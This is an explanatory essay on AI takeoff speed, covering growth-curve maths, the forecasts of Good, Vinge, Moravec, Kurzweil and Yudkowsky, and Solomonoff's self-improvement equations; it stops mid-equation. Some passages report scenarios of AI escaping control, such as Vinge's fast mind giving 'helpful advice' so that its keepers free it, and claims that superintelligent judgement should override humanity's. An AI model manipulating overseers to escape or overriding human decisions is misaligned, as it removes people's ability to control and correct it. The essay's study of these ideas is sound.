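# How fast AI could overtake humans and leave them at the margins: takeoff speed and its arguments

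## What does the claim say, and how is the speed of takeoff measured?

In writing about artificial intelligence (AI), takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Takeoff speed measures how long that period lasts. The idea goes back to a few writers who expected the period to be short: the statistician I. J. Good in 1965, and in the 1990s the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. They expected machines to start with a minor role in a world that humans run. Machines would soon do most of what matters, and the human role would shrink quickly.

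That expectation combines three claims. The first, overtaking, is that machines will surpass humans at intellectual work. The second, speed, is that they will do so within a short time. The third, marginalisation, is that humans' share of the world's thinking, production or decisions will fall a long way, whether or not anyone is physically harmed. Speed and marginalisation don't follow from overtaking, though people who argue for overtaking often write as if they did.

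Machines could overtake humans slowly, passing them in one profession after another over 150 years. Many people now hold a similar view. Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecaster, suspects in Planned Obsolescence's *Not all short timelines are created equal* that most sceptics about AI risk expect human-level AI soon but expect little to follow from it. On this view, AI that automates science speeds up research modestly, or only keeps it from stagnating. *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* (Barnett, 2020) uses "no takeoff" for the belief that economic growth never becomes very high, perhaps 30% in a year, after AI arrives. Someone who believes this can still expect humanity to build superintelligent computers.

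AI could overtake humans quickly and still leave them in charge. Shareholders usually know far less about a business than its engineers do, yet they appoint the board. Humans might likewise own, instruct and switch off machines that outthink them. Whether they could keep that position depends on law, ownership and technical control as well as on speed. In GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* (2026), Alan Chan and colleagues treat speed and marginalisation separately. They define the explosion as years of AI progress packed into months or less, and list AI systems escaping human control and marginalising humanity as one of several risks. Humans could also be marginalised slowly, over a century for example.

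Some definitions of takeoff settle part of the marginalisation question in advance. LessWrong's *AI Takeoff*, an entry on a forum where much of the debate took place, defines the end of takeoff as the point when an AI is both superintelligent and able to control the fate of civilisation.

### When it starts and how long it lasts

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means AI that can do any intellectual task a human can. Superintelligence means AI that far surpasses the best humans in practically every intellectual field. Forecasting when AGI will arrive is separate from forecasting how long it will take to get from AGI to superintelligence.

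Vinge addressed the date of takeoff and its duration separately. In 1993 he said he would be surprised if the "Singularity", his name for the arrival of greater-than-human intellect, came before 2005 or after 2030, and he repeated that range in a talk to AI practitioners (Vinge, 2010). In an earlier talk, he distinguished two cases by duration (Vinge, 2005). A hard takeoff takes perhaps less than 100 hours and has no obvious precursors. A soft takeoff takes years, and people may not agree on when it began or ended. He saw many reasons for hope about a soft takeoff but very few about a hard one, which he compared to an avalanche or an earthquake and thought might be impossible to plan for rationally.

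A forecast of when AGI will arrive does not determine a forecast of how long takeoff will last. One person may expect AGI in two years and a takeoff lasting thirty, while another expects AGI in 2060 and a takeoff lasting a weekend. Cotra thinks the main disagreement about AI risk has shifted from when AGI will arrive to how long takeoff will last. She adds that people who expect AGI soonest tend to define it less demandingly, which makes the takeoff that follows look longer than it would under a stricter definition.

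A gradual takeoff can also be fast. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* gives the example of Mount Everest's face, which is gradual in that no point on it is much higher than the point a millimetre away, but is steep. AI could likewise improve in small, continuous steps and still go from human level to far beyond within a year.

### Exponential, faster than exponential, singular

Arguments about takeoff speed depend on the shape of growth curves. Exponential growth has a constant doubling time. A quantity that starts at 1 and doubles every 12 months reaches 2, 4, 8 and then 16 after four years, and a century later it still takes 12 months to double.

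In faster-than-exponential growth, the doubling time keeps shrinking. Suppose a quantity starts at 1 and its *n*th doubling takes 12/*n* months, so the first takes 12 months, the second 6 and the third 4. It passes 1,000 after ten doublings, which take about 35 months, and passes a million after ten more, which take about 8. The doubling times still add up without limit, so the quantity is finite at every date.

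Singular growth is the special case in which the equation reaches infinity at a finite date. For example, the first doubling might take 12 months and each later one half as long as the one before: 6, 3, 1.5 and so on. However many doublings there are, together they never take more than 24 months, so the equation gives an infinite quantity at month 24. In practice, the equation fails some time before then. The two accelerating series are identical for the first 18 months, and their third doublings differ in length by only one month, so an observer could hardly tell from early data which was under way.

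In 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues took nearly 2,000 years of human population estimates and fitted a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date. It has roughly the form *N* = *C*/(*T* − *t*), where *N* is population, *C* is a constant, *t* is the current date and *T* is the date of infinity, so population doubles each time half of the remaining years run out. They put *T* at Friday, 13 November 2026. The biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, that the exact day was a joke, because it was von Foerster's birthday, and that the fit had an error of five and a half years either way.

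With that margin, someone could still defend the prediction until 2032, but the doubling times make it harder to defend. On the curve, they shrink from about 30 years in 1960 to five years in 2016 and six months at the end of 2025, according to Shendruk (2026), in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*. The actual population followed the curve until the 1990s and then fell below it. It is now about 8.3 billion, according to TechSpot's *A 1960 paper said human population would go infinite next month* (2026).

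Yakovenko's *The Math of Human Population Growth and CO2 Emissions* revisits the curve using data from 10,000 BCE to 2023. It finds that population grew exponentially but slowly at first, then gradually shifted to faster growth, and from around 1700 entered a singular phase, in which the fitted curve would reach infinity in 2030. A singular equation can therefore describe the world well for most of three centuries and still give no usable forecast of the next thirty years. Vinge borrowed the term "singularity" from mathematics to mean a place where some regularity breaks down, and said that nothing need become infinite there.

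### What the clock measures

A duration needs a start, an end and something to measure in between, and writers on takeoff have chosen all three differently.

The commonest choice is ability. The philosopher Nick Bostrom starts the clock when a system is roughly at human level and stops it when the system's intelligence vastly exceeds that of all humanity combined. By Barnett's summary, Bostrom calls the takeoff fast if this takes minutes, hours or days, moderate if it takes months or years, and slow if it takes decades or centuries. (Vinge's soft takeoff, which takes years, is therefore only moderate for Bostrom.)

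Baumann, in *A framework for thinking about AI timescales*, objects to measuring takeoff from AGI. AI's strengths and weaknesses differ from those of humans. It was superhuman at chess and Go while it still lacked common sense. By the time an AI matches humans at the last skill where they lead, it will already be far ahead of them at most others. For Baumann, "human-level AI" therefore marks the end of the transition. This seems right to me as a description of any AI so far, and it makes a measurement that starts at AGI much less meaningful.

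Tom Davidson measured takeoff from an earlier starting point. In work for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, he estimated in 2023 that it would take about three years to go from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to AI that could automate all of them. Davidson (2023), in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff*, guessed that the further step from AGI to superintelligence would take less than a year unless humanity chose to go slower. The same forecast therefore gives a takeoff of about three years by Davidson's measure, but less than one year if takeoff is measured from AGI to superintelligence.

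The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) measures takeoff from the point when a single company has an Automated Coder, an AI that can replace a project's entire coding staff. The end point is an AI whose lead over the best humans is twice the best humans' lead over the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks. In 2026 the AI Futures Project reworded the starting point as the moment when the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than give up AI for coding. A company could reach that point while its engineers still did useful work, so the new wording probably makes takeoff start earlier.

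Cotra proposes another measure, based on research progress: how many years of progress, at the old human pace, fields such as batteries, materials and robotics make in each calendar year. On the fast view she describes, AI improves itself to far beyond human level within months while physical technology hardly changes, and then centuries' worth of inventions arrive in months, weeks or days. The takeoff would therefore be visible in AI's abilities well before it was visible in factories. On the slow view, AI's self-improvement speeds up only once machines also automate the physical work behind AI, including chipmaking, but the whole change still takes only years.

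Economic output is another measure, and it gives different results. Several definitions of slow takeoff depend on how quickly world output doubles. Baumann prefers AI's share of the economy, and suggests measuring how long that share takes to rise from 10% to 90%. He also questions the use of clock time. If the economy normally doubles every 20 years and quadruples during the transition, 40 years of "economic time" have passed, even if the transition takes three calendar years. "Political time" would count shifts in the relative power of people, institutions and values in the same way. A takeoff could be fast in calendar time but much slower by either of these measures.

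Control over decisions is the measure closest to marginalisation, and the hardest to assess. Baumann considers measuring the share of resources that AI controls, but thinks it is similar enough to AI's share of economic activity to treat the two as one. The difference matters for marginalisation, because AI could do 90% of the work while humans owned all the proceeds and made the large decisions.

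### From 1% to 99%

If the amount of human thinking stays constant and machine thinking multiplies by a fixed factor *g* each year, we can calculate how long machines would take to go from doing 1% of all thinking to 99%. The ratio of machine to human thinking has to rise from 1 to 99 to 99 to 1, which is a 99 × 99 = 9,801-fold increase. This takes ln 9,801 / ln *g* years: about 13.3 years if machine thinking doubles each year, 4.0 years if it grows 10-fold and 2.9 years if it grows 25-fold.

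| Years after machines reach 1% | Machine share at 2× a year | at 10× a year | at 25× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 1 | 2% | 9% | 20% |
| 2 | 4% | 50% | 86% |
| 3 | 7% | 91% | 99% |
| 4 | 14% | 99% | over 99% |
| 7 | 56% | over 99% | over 99% |
| 10 | 91% | over 99% | over 99% |

Humans do as much thinking in the last row as in the first, but their share falls sharply because the total has grown. Machine thinking grows exponentially here, so machines can overtake humans quickly without the growth rate rising, provided that rate is high. The early phase gives little warning, because when machine thinking grows tenfold each year, machines do only about 0.01% of the thinking two years before they reach 1%.

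*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) gives the largest factor, 25 times as many AI copies each year. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that the computing power available for running AI grows about 2.5 times a year, while the computing power needed to run AI of a given ability falls about tenfold. Human research effort grows by less than 5% a year. Including 5% human growth in the calculation barely changes the result at 25 times a year, and lengthens it from 13.3 to 14.3 years at 2 times a year. MacAskill and Moorhouse consider 25 a low figure for as long as current trends last, because it leaves out any gain from smarter AI. Their more cautious projection for a whole decade averages just over 10 times a year. It assumes that physical limits end the growth of computing and that AI doesn't speed up its own improvement.

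Baumann's interval, from 10% to 90%, requires only an 81-fold increase in the ratio of machine to human thinking, which takes 1.9 years if the ratio grows tenfold a year. If the ratio grows by a constant factor each year, going from 10% to 50% takes as long as going from 50% to 90%. If the second half went faster, either machine thinking would be growing faster than exponentially or human thinking would be shrinking.

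AI's share of the work at one company has recently grown at this sort of pace. According to GovAI, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported that AI systems completed 26% of its internal research and development work with only high-level supervision as of August 2026, up from 1% five months earlier. The ratio of that work to the rest rose about 35-fold. But this share covers only one company's tasks, and it can jump when staff hand over work that AI could already do, so it doesn't translate into a growth factor for machine thinking.

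The calculation also assumes that the factor stays constant for years and, most importantly, that human and machine thinking can be added together. MacAskill and Moorhouse add them by measuring AI research effort as the number of human researchers who would contribute the same amount. They then assume that this effort grows in proportion to the number of AI copies, though they acknowledge that this is debatable. Quantity doesn't always make up for quality. In 1999, Garry Kasparov won a chess game against "the world", a team in which four strong players suggested moves and tens of thousands of people analysed them and voted.

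Adding human and machine hours together can also understate how much humans matter. Suppose that every 99 hours of machine research need one hour of human checking before anyone can use the results. Once machines do 99% of the thinking, checking takes up every human hour, and any further machine work has to wait. The machine share keeps rising towards 100%, but the number of human checkers limits how quickly research becomes usable.

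## Why did early writers expect humans to be left behind so quickly?

Early writers expected machines to take over the design of their own successors, with almost no role for humans in checking the work. Progress would then run at the machines' pace. Estimates of that pace ranged from a fraction of a second to several decades, a difference of more than a billionfold. The writers also disagreed about whether people should mind being left behind.

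### Machines that design machines

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far outdoes any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one such activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow and leave human intelligence far behind.

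The first steps are hard to dispute, but the argument defines the machine as one that far outdoes everyone at everything, so it has overtaken humans before it designs anything. The design step adds only that the gap will widen, not how fast. Every premise would still hold if the machine took ten years to design a successor 1% better than itself.

Three years earlier, Good had argued in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* that machines would overtake humans. He thought the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine with a baby's potential would then cost many times more, but one with the potential of a baby Newton would cost only a small percentage more than that. People could educate this machine, teach it how it was built and ask it to design a larger and far cheaper one. Medicine and other pressing fields would then make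 "giant strides every month". He used "explosive" to mean far faster than any previous scientific development. This is a weaker claim than saying that growth would keep accelerating.

The lizard comparison gives a reason to expect fast progress. If nearly all the difficulty lies below the level of an ordinary baby, a project that reaches that level has almost reached Newton's. Good's evidence was that evolution took billions of years to produce a baby but spent only about a million of them on human forms.

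He also listed ways he could be wrong. A very large artificial brain might be impossible to organise, just as some companies and countries are too big to run well. Machines might also reach a ceiling, though he doubted they would, and remain useful mainly for finding information, translating, and producing some uninspired music and poetry. An associate editor of the book added that some scientific problems might be so hard that even an excellent AI would need a very long time to make progress.

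Yudkowsky shifted the focus from machines designing machines to a program rewriting itself. In 1998 he divided the transition into two stages. In the first, which he called the Horizon, the first minds with greater than human ability speed up technology, and better technology produces more such minds. This stage could last a generation. In the second, a "seed" AI improves its own code, the improved version improves it again, and the whole process might take a fraction of a second. He could make the second stage so much shorter because it needs only changes to software, whereas the Horizon depends on laboratories and factories.

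Yudkowsky (1998), in *Singularity Analysis*, described the second loop in terms of the available computing power, the program's intelligence, and its efficiency, meaning how much intelligence it gets from a given amount of computing power. A more intelligent program is better at improving its own code, which raises its efficiency and therefore its intelligence again, even on the same hardware. The process continues if each gain is large enough to produce another of similar size, but stalls if the gains shrink too quickly. Yudkowsky expected the worst stall to come early, while the program could tune its parts but didn't yet understand its overall design. After that he expected "a sharp snap upwards" that would start below human level and go straight past it.

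Yudkowsky suggested that the sudden gain might come from wasted computing power. If the first seed AI needed a hundred times the computing power of a human brain, then once it had made itself as efficient as the brain, its old abilities would take up 1% of its hardware and the other 99% would be free for new ones. This is a better argument for a fast takeoff than Good's, because it identifies unused capacity that better code could release at once. But it depends on the first AI being wasteful, and if human programmers wrote something more efficient than the brain, the AI might reach human level on a tenth of the brain's power and have no spare capacity. Yudkowsky accepted that it could then stay at human level through two or three doublings of hardware. He put the upper limit at ten years but gave no calculation for it.

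Yudkowsky was replying to the philosopher Max More, who doubted that human-level AI would lead straight to superintelligence, and he repeatedly conceded that More might be right. Humans are all roughly equally intelligent, which could mean that minds tend to get stuck at about that level. Yudkowsky answered that people can't rewire their own brains, so their plateau is weak evidence about a system that can. His answer weakens the evidence that AI would stall at human level, but it isn't evidence that AI wouldn't.

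### Hardware on a trend

The roboticist Hans Moravec, whose book *Mind Children* appeared in 1988, predicted when machines would catch up with humans without assuming a sudden leap. He reasoned that machine ability follows computing power and that computing power grows at a steady rate, so the date could be calculated from the size of the brain.

In *The Age of Robots*, Moravec (1993) started from the retina, the best understood large circuit in the human nervous system. Computer vision programs needed about a billion calculations a second to match its detection of edges and motion. Scaling up to the whole brain gave ten trillion calculations a second, equal to 10,000 supercomputers of the time. In *Robots Inherit Human Minds*, Moravec (1994) equated the same figure to a million personal computers. Calculating machines had improved a thousandfold every twenty years for most of the century,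 so a millionfold improvement would take forty years. At that rate, one personal computer would match the brain's computing power in about 2034.

He expected general-purpose robots to develop alongside the hardware in four generations, each lasting about a decade and having about thirty times the computing power of the last. Robots of the 2000s, with roughly the brainpower of a reptile, would see, move and handle objects but learn almost nothing. Those of the 2010s would learn from success and failure, and those of the 2020s would rehearse tasks in a simulation of their surroundings. Those of the 2030s would reason, and could carry out an order such as "make a smarter robot". At each step, the robots themselves would run a process that supercomputers at the factory had handled under human supervision a decade earlier, so human involvement would end one job at a time.

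The forecast depends little on how much computing power the brain has. In *Power and Presence*, Moravec (1998) raised his estimate tenfold, to about 100 trillion calculations a second, but on his trend a factor of ten delays the forecast by less than seven years. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) reported that a minority at a 1992 workshop on thinking machines suspected that single neurons compute far more than most people believed. If so, computers might have been ten billion times too weak, but they would still catch up by about 2059 if the trend lasted.

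Moravec's argument depends more on his other premise, that AI tends to improve as fast as researchers get faster computers (*When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, 1998). But powerful enough hardware only makes human-level AI possible. Someone still has to find the program, and the trend doesn't show how long that takes.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil applied the same kind of reasoning to technology as a whole in *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001). He argued that each stage of technology supplies the tools for the next, so the rate of progress keeps rising. He plotted 49 calculating machines from the twentieth century and found that computing speed per dollar doubled every three years up to 1950, every two years up to 1966, and every year by the time he wrote. This growth is faster than exponential, though he said it would stay finite and only look infinite to people living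 through it. He expected humans to merge with their machines along the way, so his forecast has no single moment at which machines overtake people.

Kurzweil estimated that the rate of progress doubles every decade, so the twenty-first century would see about 20,000 years of progress at the 2001 rate. He seems to have counted each decade at the rate it reaches only at its end. If the rate rises smoothly instead, the total is about 14,800 years, which hardly weakens his point. A bigger problem is that there is no agreed way to measure a "year of progress".

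### Faster minds and better minds

Vinge based his argument on how quickly different kinds of mind can test ideas. Animals often adapt no faster than natural selection can try out variations on living bodies. Humans can simulate outcomes in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. Machines that ran such simulations much faster still would differ from us as much as we differ from other animals. They could also create even more intelligent minds sooner than we could. He therefore expected the change to be faster than any earlier technical revolution, and thought the world might be "post-human" within a month or two, or even a day or two.

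Vinge argued that competition would keep anyone from stopping AI development. Every advance in automation brings an economic, military or even artistic advantage, so a ban merely ensures that someone else gets there first. He thought this would hold even if every government were terrified of the result, but he didn't discuss whether frightened governments might find ways to monitor one another. He also used competition to argue against building safety rules into the machines. Rules strict enough to work would make a machine less capable, and competitors would prefer the more capable and more dangerous version.

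Vinge's essay relies heavily on a distinction between two kinds of superintelligence. "Weak superhumanity" is a human-like mind that runs faster. Vinge imagined one locked in a house by keepers who think a million times more slowly. At that rate, half a minute of the keepers' time gives the prisoner about a year to think, and three weeks gives it more than 57,000 years. He had little doubt that it would find "helpful advice" that led its keepers to set it free.

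By "strong superhumanity," Vinge meant a better kind of mind than a human's, not just a faster one. He asked whether a thousand years of very fast dog thought would add up to any human insight. Presumably it wouldn't, because a dog lacks the right kind of mind.

Vinge's larger conclusions depend on strong superhumanity. Humans didn't outdo other animals by thinking animal thoughts faster, so his comparison with evolution hardly applies to a mind that only thinks human thoughts faster. Such a mind would do human science very quickly, but it would still have to wait for its experiments to finish, and it could explain its results to us. It might escape confinement, but it wouldn't bring about what Vinge meant by a singularity, a point where our models of the world become useless.

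Weak superhumanity could lead to the strong kind. Vinge remarked in passing that a dog's mind might achieve something if someone cleverly rewired it before speeding it up. Unlike dogs, humans study their own brains, and very fast human-like researchers might work out how to improve them. The length of the takeoff would then depend on how difficult that research was, which we can't infer from how fast the researchers think.

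In *Technological Singularity*, a reprint with notes he added in 2003, Vinge (2013) thought the strongest argument against the Singularity was that people might never learn to organise enough software to make a superhuman mind. He half-jokingly proposed a law that the most software can achieve grows only with the logarithm of what the hardware can do. Under this law, if hardware improves a thousandfold every twenty years, software gains the same fixed amount each time, so exponential progress in chips produces only linear progress in ability.

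The 2003 notes also give wider limits for the two kinds of takeoff than Vinge used two years later. In the notes, a hard takeoff lasts a few hundred hours and a soft one takes decades, perhaps more than a century. Vinge named Moravec's account as an example of a soft takeoff.

### What would be left for humans to do

In 1962 Good wrote that human scientists "might have to take a back seat", which may be the plainest early statement of the claim that AI would push humans to the margins. In 1965 he called the ultraintelligent machine the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. He thought human survival depended on building it early. He wanted a single such machine, run by the United Nations, and hoped it would give sensible political advice, including on the unemployment it had helped to cause. In his picture, humans do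 very little of the thinking but still give the orders, and they keep that position only if the machine is docile.

Vinge rejected Good's condition that the machine be docile, arguing that such a machine would no more be humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits. He also expected people to lose ground before any such machine arrived. In 1993 he wrote that automation was already replacing people in higher and higher-level jobs, so that truly productive work was becoming "the domain of a steadily smaller and more elite fraction of humanity". The share of people doing such work could shrink in this way without superintelligence.

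Vinge had mixed feelings about the outcome. He thought that humans could go extinct, and that a world that used human-like minds as components in larger machines might be even more frightening. The best he could imagine for people who stayed as they were was kind treatment, perhaps with the appearance of being in charge. He had hoped that "intelligence amplification", using computers to make people more capable, would be a safer path, but concluded only that it might give humanity more options. Despite his optimism about technology, he said he would be more comfortable if these events were a thousand years away rather than twenty.

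Moravec wrote that human culture still depended on people, but that machines played a greater part each year in maintaining and extending it. He expected that they would eventually maintain, reproduce and improve themselves, and that culture could then go on without us. He described a humanity "usurped by its own artificial progeny" but was cheerful about it, because he regarded the machines as our children.

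Moravec described in unusual detail what would happen to humans. Robots would run farming and manufacturing while people earned a living by amusing one another. But robots don't buy entertainment, so money would pile up in the automated industries. The owners of those industries would collect the profits, but everyone else would outvote them. Moravec suggested taxing the robot companies and paying the money out as pensions, with a retirement age that fell gradually towards birth, giving the whole human race a "long, comfortable retirement". He compared this to life in the Gulf oil states, where foreign workers do much of what robots would do.

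By around 2050, humans would do almost none of the work and little of the serious thinking, but would still make the laws. Moravec called the vote one of the very few advantages they would keep. He wanted laws built into the robot companies' software, along with a duty to police one another. He also expected companies competing for customers to learn to steer people "like adults redirecting toddlers", but he did not draw the conclusion that they could steer people's votes in the same way, which would weaken human control over the laws. The Futurist's *Robots* (1999), summarising his later book, said that people would own the companies only in name and might live like animals in a nature reserve, or like pets.

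Kurzweil gave the most extreme figures and was the least worried. He expected non-biological intelligence to be trillions of trillions of times more powerful than human intelligence by 2100. Satisfying the wishes of biological humans would take only a "trivial portion" of it, since even a billionth would exceed human intelligence a million billion times over. People could therefore receive superb service while contributing practically nothing. He didn't think this pushed humanity aside, because he counted the merged civilisation of humans and machines as human. That conclusion depends on his definition of "human", and anyone who chose not to merge would still have only a tiny share of the civilisation's intelligence.

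The young Yudkowsky went furthest. He argued that human society rests on our limitations and couldn't survive an intelligence without them, and that a superintelligence's judgement should override ours because it would be better at working out what is good. The announcement of his first essay on the subject, *Staring Into The Singularity & Algernon's Law* (Yudkowsky, 1996), gave an interim meaning of life: "Get to the Singularity as fast as possible!" In 1998 he wrote that if it came to a choice, he would side with the superintelligences against humanity. By the time of *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001), he was working on how to design a benevolent AI. This change in whether he welcomed a fast takeoff need not have changed his view of how fast it would be.

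### How the dates have turned out

Most of these writers gave dates. In 1962 Good guessed 1978, and three years later he thought an ultraintelligent machine would more likely than not exist within the twentieth century. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), Bostrom made a case for superhuman AI within the first third of the twenty-first century. Kurzweil predicted the Singularity by 2045 in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), according to the Wikipedia article *Technological singularity*.

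| Forecast | Expected date | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Good, 1962: machines that redesign themselves and an explosion in science | 1978 | Missed |
| Good, 1965: an ultraintelligent machine | By 2000 | Missed |
| Moravec, 1993: mass-produced general-purpose robots | 2000–2010 | Missed |
| Vinge, 1993: greater-than-human intelligence | 2005–2030 | Four years left |
| Bostrom, 1998: superhuman AI | By about 2033 | Open |
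| Moravec, 1994: robots that reason like humans | 2030–2040 | Open |
| Kurzweil, 2005: the Singularity | By 2045 | Open |

Good was wrong twice about when the machine would arrive, but his claim about speed was that an explosion would follow if people built one. Nobody had built one by 1978 or by 2000, so those years didn't test that claim. The same is true of Vinge's hard takeoff and Yudkowsky's fraction of a second. Vinge could also turn out to be right about the date but badly wrong about the month or two.

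Moravec's forecast is easier to test because he predicted a new generation of robots each decade, which sets both dates and a pace. His hardware forecast has done well. In 1998 he expected cheap machines to match the brain's computing power in the 2020s, and the best graphics cards for home computers now perform roughly 100 trillion simple calculations a second, his revised figure for the brain. But the robots are late. He thought the robots of the 2010s might become the largest industry on earth, and even the general-purpose robots he expected before them hadn't reached the mass market by 2020. So ability didn't simply follow computing power, and that counts against the pace he expected as well as the dates.

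Moravec also got the order of progress wrong. He knew that reasoning was easier for machines than seeing and moving. In the early 1970s, some programs already reasoned about as well as college freshmen, while the best robot programs took hours to find and pick up a few blocks. Yet he expected reasoning programs to depend on information that people had organized for them until robots could supply a working model of the world. Language models instead learned much of what they needed to know about the world from text, and could reason about everyday life before robots could reliably tidy a kitchen.

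Good's lizard comparison has the same problem, and here it leads to an error about speed. He expected machines to pass quickly from ordinary human ability to genius because he pictured intelligence as a single scale, with the lizard near the bottom and Newton just above the baby. But AI's strengths differ from ours, as Baumann objected, so machines have improved at different rates in different skills. A machine may pass through the human range quickly in one skill and take decades in another, so the short distance from baby to Newton can't by itself show that the whole transition will be quick.

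In January 2001, Kurzweil wrote that the world would see a century of progress, at the 2001 rate, within 25 years. That deadline also passed, in January 2026, but nobody can say whether he was right because there is no agreed unit of progress.

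## When does self-improvement run away, and when does it only speed up?

Once machines design their own successors, progress could accelerate without limit, settle at a higher steady rate or fade out. The outcome depends on how much harder each improvement is than the last, and on how long each one takes to make and put to use.

Yudkowsky gave a short argument for unlimited acceleration in 1996. In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, the AI theorist Marcus Hutter (2012) considers it the most compelling case for a singularity. It starts from Moore's law, the trend by which human engineers double computing speed about every two years. Suppose AI systems as capable as those engineers take over the work and run on the computers they design. Their first doubling takes two years. They then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year and the one after that takes six months. The doublings take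 2, 1, 0.5, 0.25 years and so on, which add up to four years.

The researchers in this argument never become cleverer than human engineers. They only become faster, and all of the acceleration comes from that.

### Solomonoff's equations

The AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, had already worked out a fuller version. In his account, people spend a fixed sum each year on AI researchers, and the researchers make computing cheaper, so the same sum buys more of them the following year. He wrote this as two equations:

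d*c*/d*t* = *Rx*

d(ln *x*)/d*t* = *Ac*

Here *t* is time in years, *c* is the size of the computer science community, human and artificial, and *x* is the computing power that a dollar buys. Both *c* and *x* start at 1, when the community is all human. *R* is yearly spending on AI, scaled so that *R* = 1 buys the equivalent of the whole human community in one year at the starting price. The left side of the second equation is the percentage growth rate of *x*, and *A* sets how much growth a community of a given size produces. Solomonoff assumed that human researchers alone would double *x* every four years, so *A* is (ln 2)/4, or about 0.173.

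The two equations combine into one. Because *R* is constant, the growth of *c* speeds up at the rate *R* × d*x*/d*t*. By the second equation, that equals *Ac* × *Rx*, which is *Ac* × d*c*/d*t*, and this is also the rate at which *Ac*²/2 rises. So d*c*/d*t* and *Ac*²/2 always rise by the same amount, and the starting values fix the difference between them:

d*c*/d*t* = *A*(*c*² − 1)/2 + *R*

The squared term causes the runaway. Once the community is large, doubling it makes it grow four times as fast, so each doubling takes about half as long as the last, as in Yudkowsky's series. Solomonoff gave the time to infinity as 4.62, 11.11 and 21.51 years for *R* = 1, 0.1 and 0.01. Integrating the equation directly gives about 4.5, 11.0 and 21.4 years, so his figures are slightly too long. Money matters surprisingly little, since cutting the budget a hundredfold makes the time to infinity less than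 five times as long.

He also estimated when this would happen. He guessed that hardware with the power of one human brain cost $10 million in 1985, and that 10,000 such machines would match the world's computer scientists. Those machines would have cost $100 billion in 1985 but would cost only $100 million by 2025. Spending $10 million a year from then on gives *R* = 0.1, which puts the "infinity point" in about 2036, provided someone has worked out how to program the machines. The community would take 5.3 years to double and another 4.5 to reach ten times its original size. It would reach a hundred times its original size one year later, and infinity six weeks after that.

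Solomonoff warned that infinities usually mean the equations have stopped being valid. He thought the weak point was the steady fall in the cost of computing, which had required a series of radically new technologies, from vacuum tubes to integrated circuits. His confidence that more would be discovered was only "a faith based on performance of the past". He therefore predicted growth of at least a hundredfold in the eleven years, rather than infinite growth. But his equation reaches a hundredfold only six weeks before the eleven years are up. If it failed a year earlier than that, the community would have grown about tenfold.

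Such equations can still be useful, as Sandberg argues in *An overview of models of technological singularity* (2009). Newton's and Einstein's equations of gravity also reach infinity, and physicists still use them where they work. Economists often model the growth of knowledge with equations that rule out an explosion. Sandberg objects that this treats a simplified model as if it had to hold forever.

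### When improvements get harder

Yudkowsky and Solomonoff both assume that a given amount of research always raises computing power by the same percentage. The economist Robin Hanson challenged this kind of assumption in a 1998 reply to Vinge. He described an engineer that makes itself 1% smarter and then uses the extra intelligence to do it again. If each 1% is no harder to gain than the last, the steps keep getting shorter. If the first takes a month, infinitely many steps take only 101 months in total. But if the engineer makes the easiest improvements first, later ones are harder, and the steps may not get shorter at all.

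Hanson's examples came from ordinary learning. Schools teach the most valuable ideas first, so each extra year of education adds less. Factory workers improve more slowly the longer they have practised. Average IQ scores rose a great deal in the twentieth century, but at a steady rate. His example closest to AI was engineering. Computers had made engineers far more capable for decades, but Moore's law hadn't sped up, because their design problems had become harder too.

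That last example is weaker than it looks. In *Sustained Strong Recursion* (2008), Yudkowsky asked how much the chipmaker Intel would slow down if its engineers could use only computers from 1998. He thought it would be badly wrong to expect progress to drop to its 1998 level. If better tools make only a modest difference to human engineers, the history of better tools is a poor guide to what would happen if computers did the engineering themselves. Hanson's general point still holds, because the problems get harder whoever works on them.

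In 2018 the computer scientist Ed Felten, writing for Princeton CITP, a university centre for technology policy, looked at the ratings of chess programs since the 1980s. Computing power and algorithms had both improved exponentially, but ratings had risen in almost a straight line for more than 30 years. If designing machines is like playing chess, he argued, exponential growth in a machine's intelligence will bring only steady gains in its skill as a designer. A machine's intelligence at time *T* would then grow roughly as *T* log *T*, barely faster than a straight line. Felten thought it very plausible, though not certain, that machine design works like this, and he thought that was enough to undermine Good's word "unquestionably".

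But the straight line depends on the rating scale. In chess's Elo ratings, a player with a 100-point lead has an expected score of 64%. The philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, points out that Elo is the logarithm of a more basic measure of strength, the odds of beating a given opponent. Every 100 points multiplies those odds by about 1.8, so the same programs improved exponentially when measured by odds. Felten needs to know how much a gain in ability shortens the work of finding the next one, and neither scale measures that.

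The philosopher David Thorstad makes a similar objection to Bostrom. Bostrom assumed that an AI's research power rises in proportion to its intelligence, and that further improvement becomes easier in the same proportion. Together, these assumptions make the rate of improvement proportional to the square of intelligence, which gives singular growth. The *Summary* of Thorstad's critique traces the second assumption to the idea that AI's intelligence has doubled every 18 months. Thorstad replies that intelligence has grown much more slowly than the hardware behind it. His reply is hard to dispute for chess ratings, but there is no agreed unit for counting doublings of intelligence in general.

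### The balance between effort and difficulty

Hanson's objection fits into Solomonoff's model with one change to the second equation:

d(ln *x*)/d*t* = *Acx*^(−*β*)

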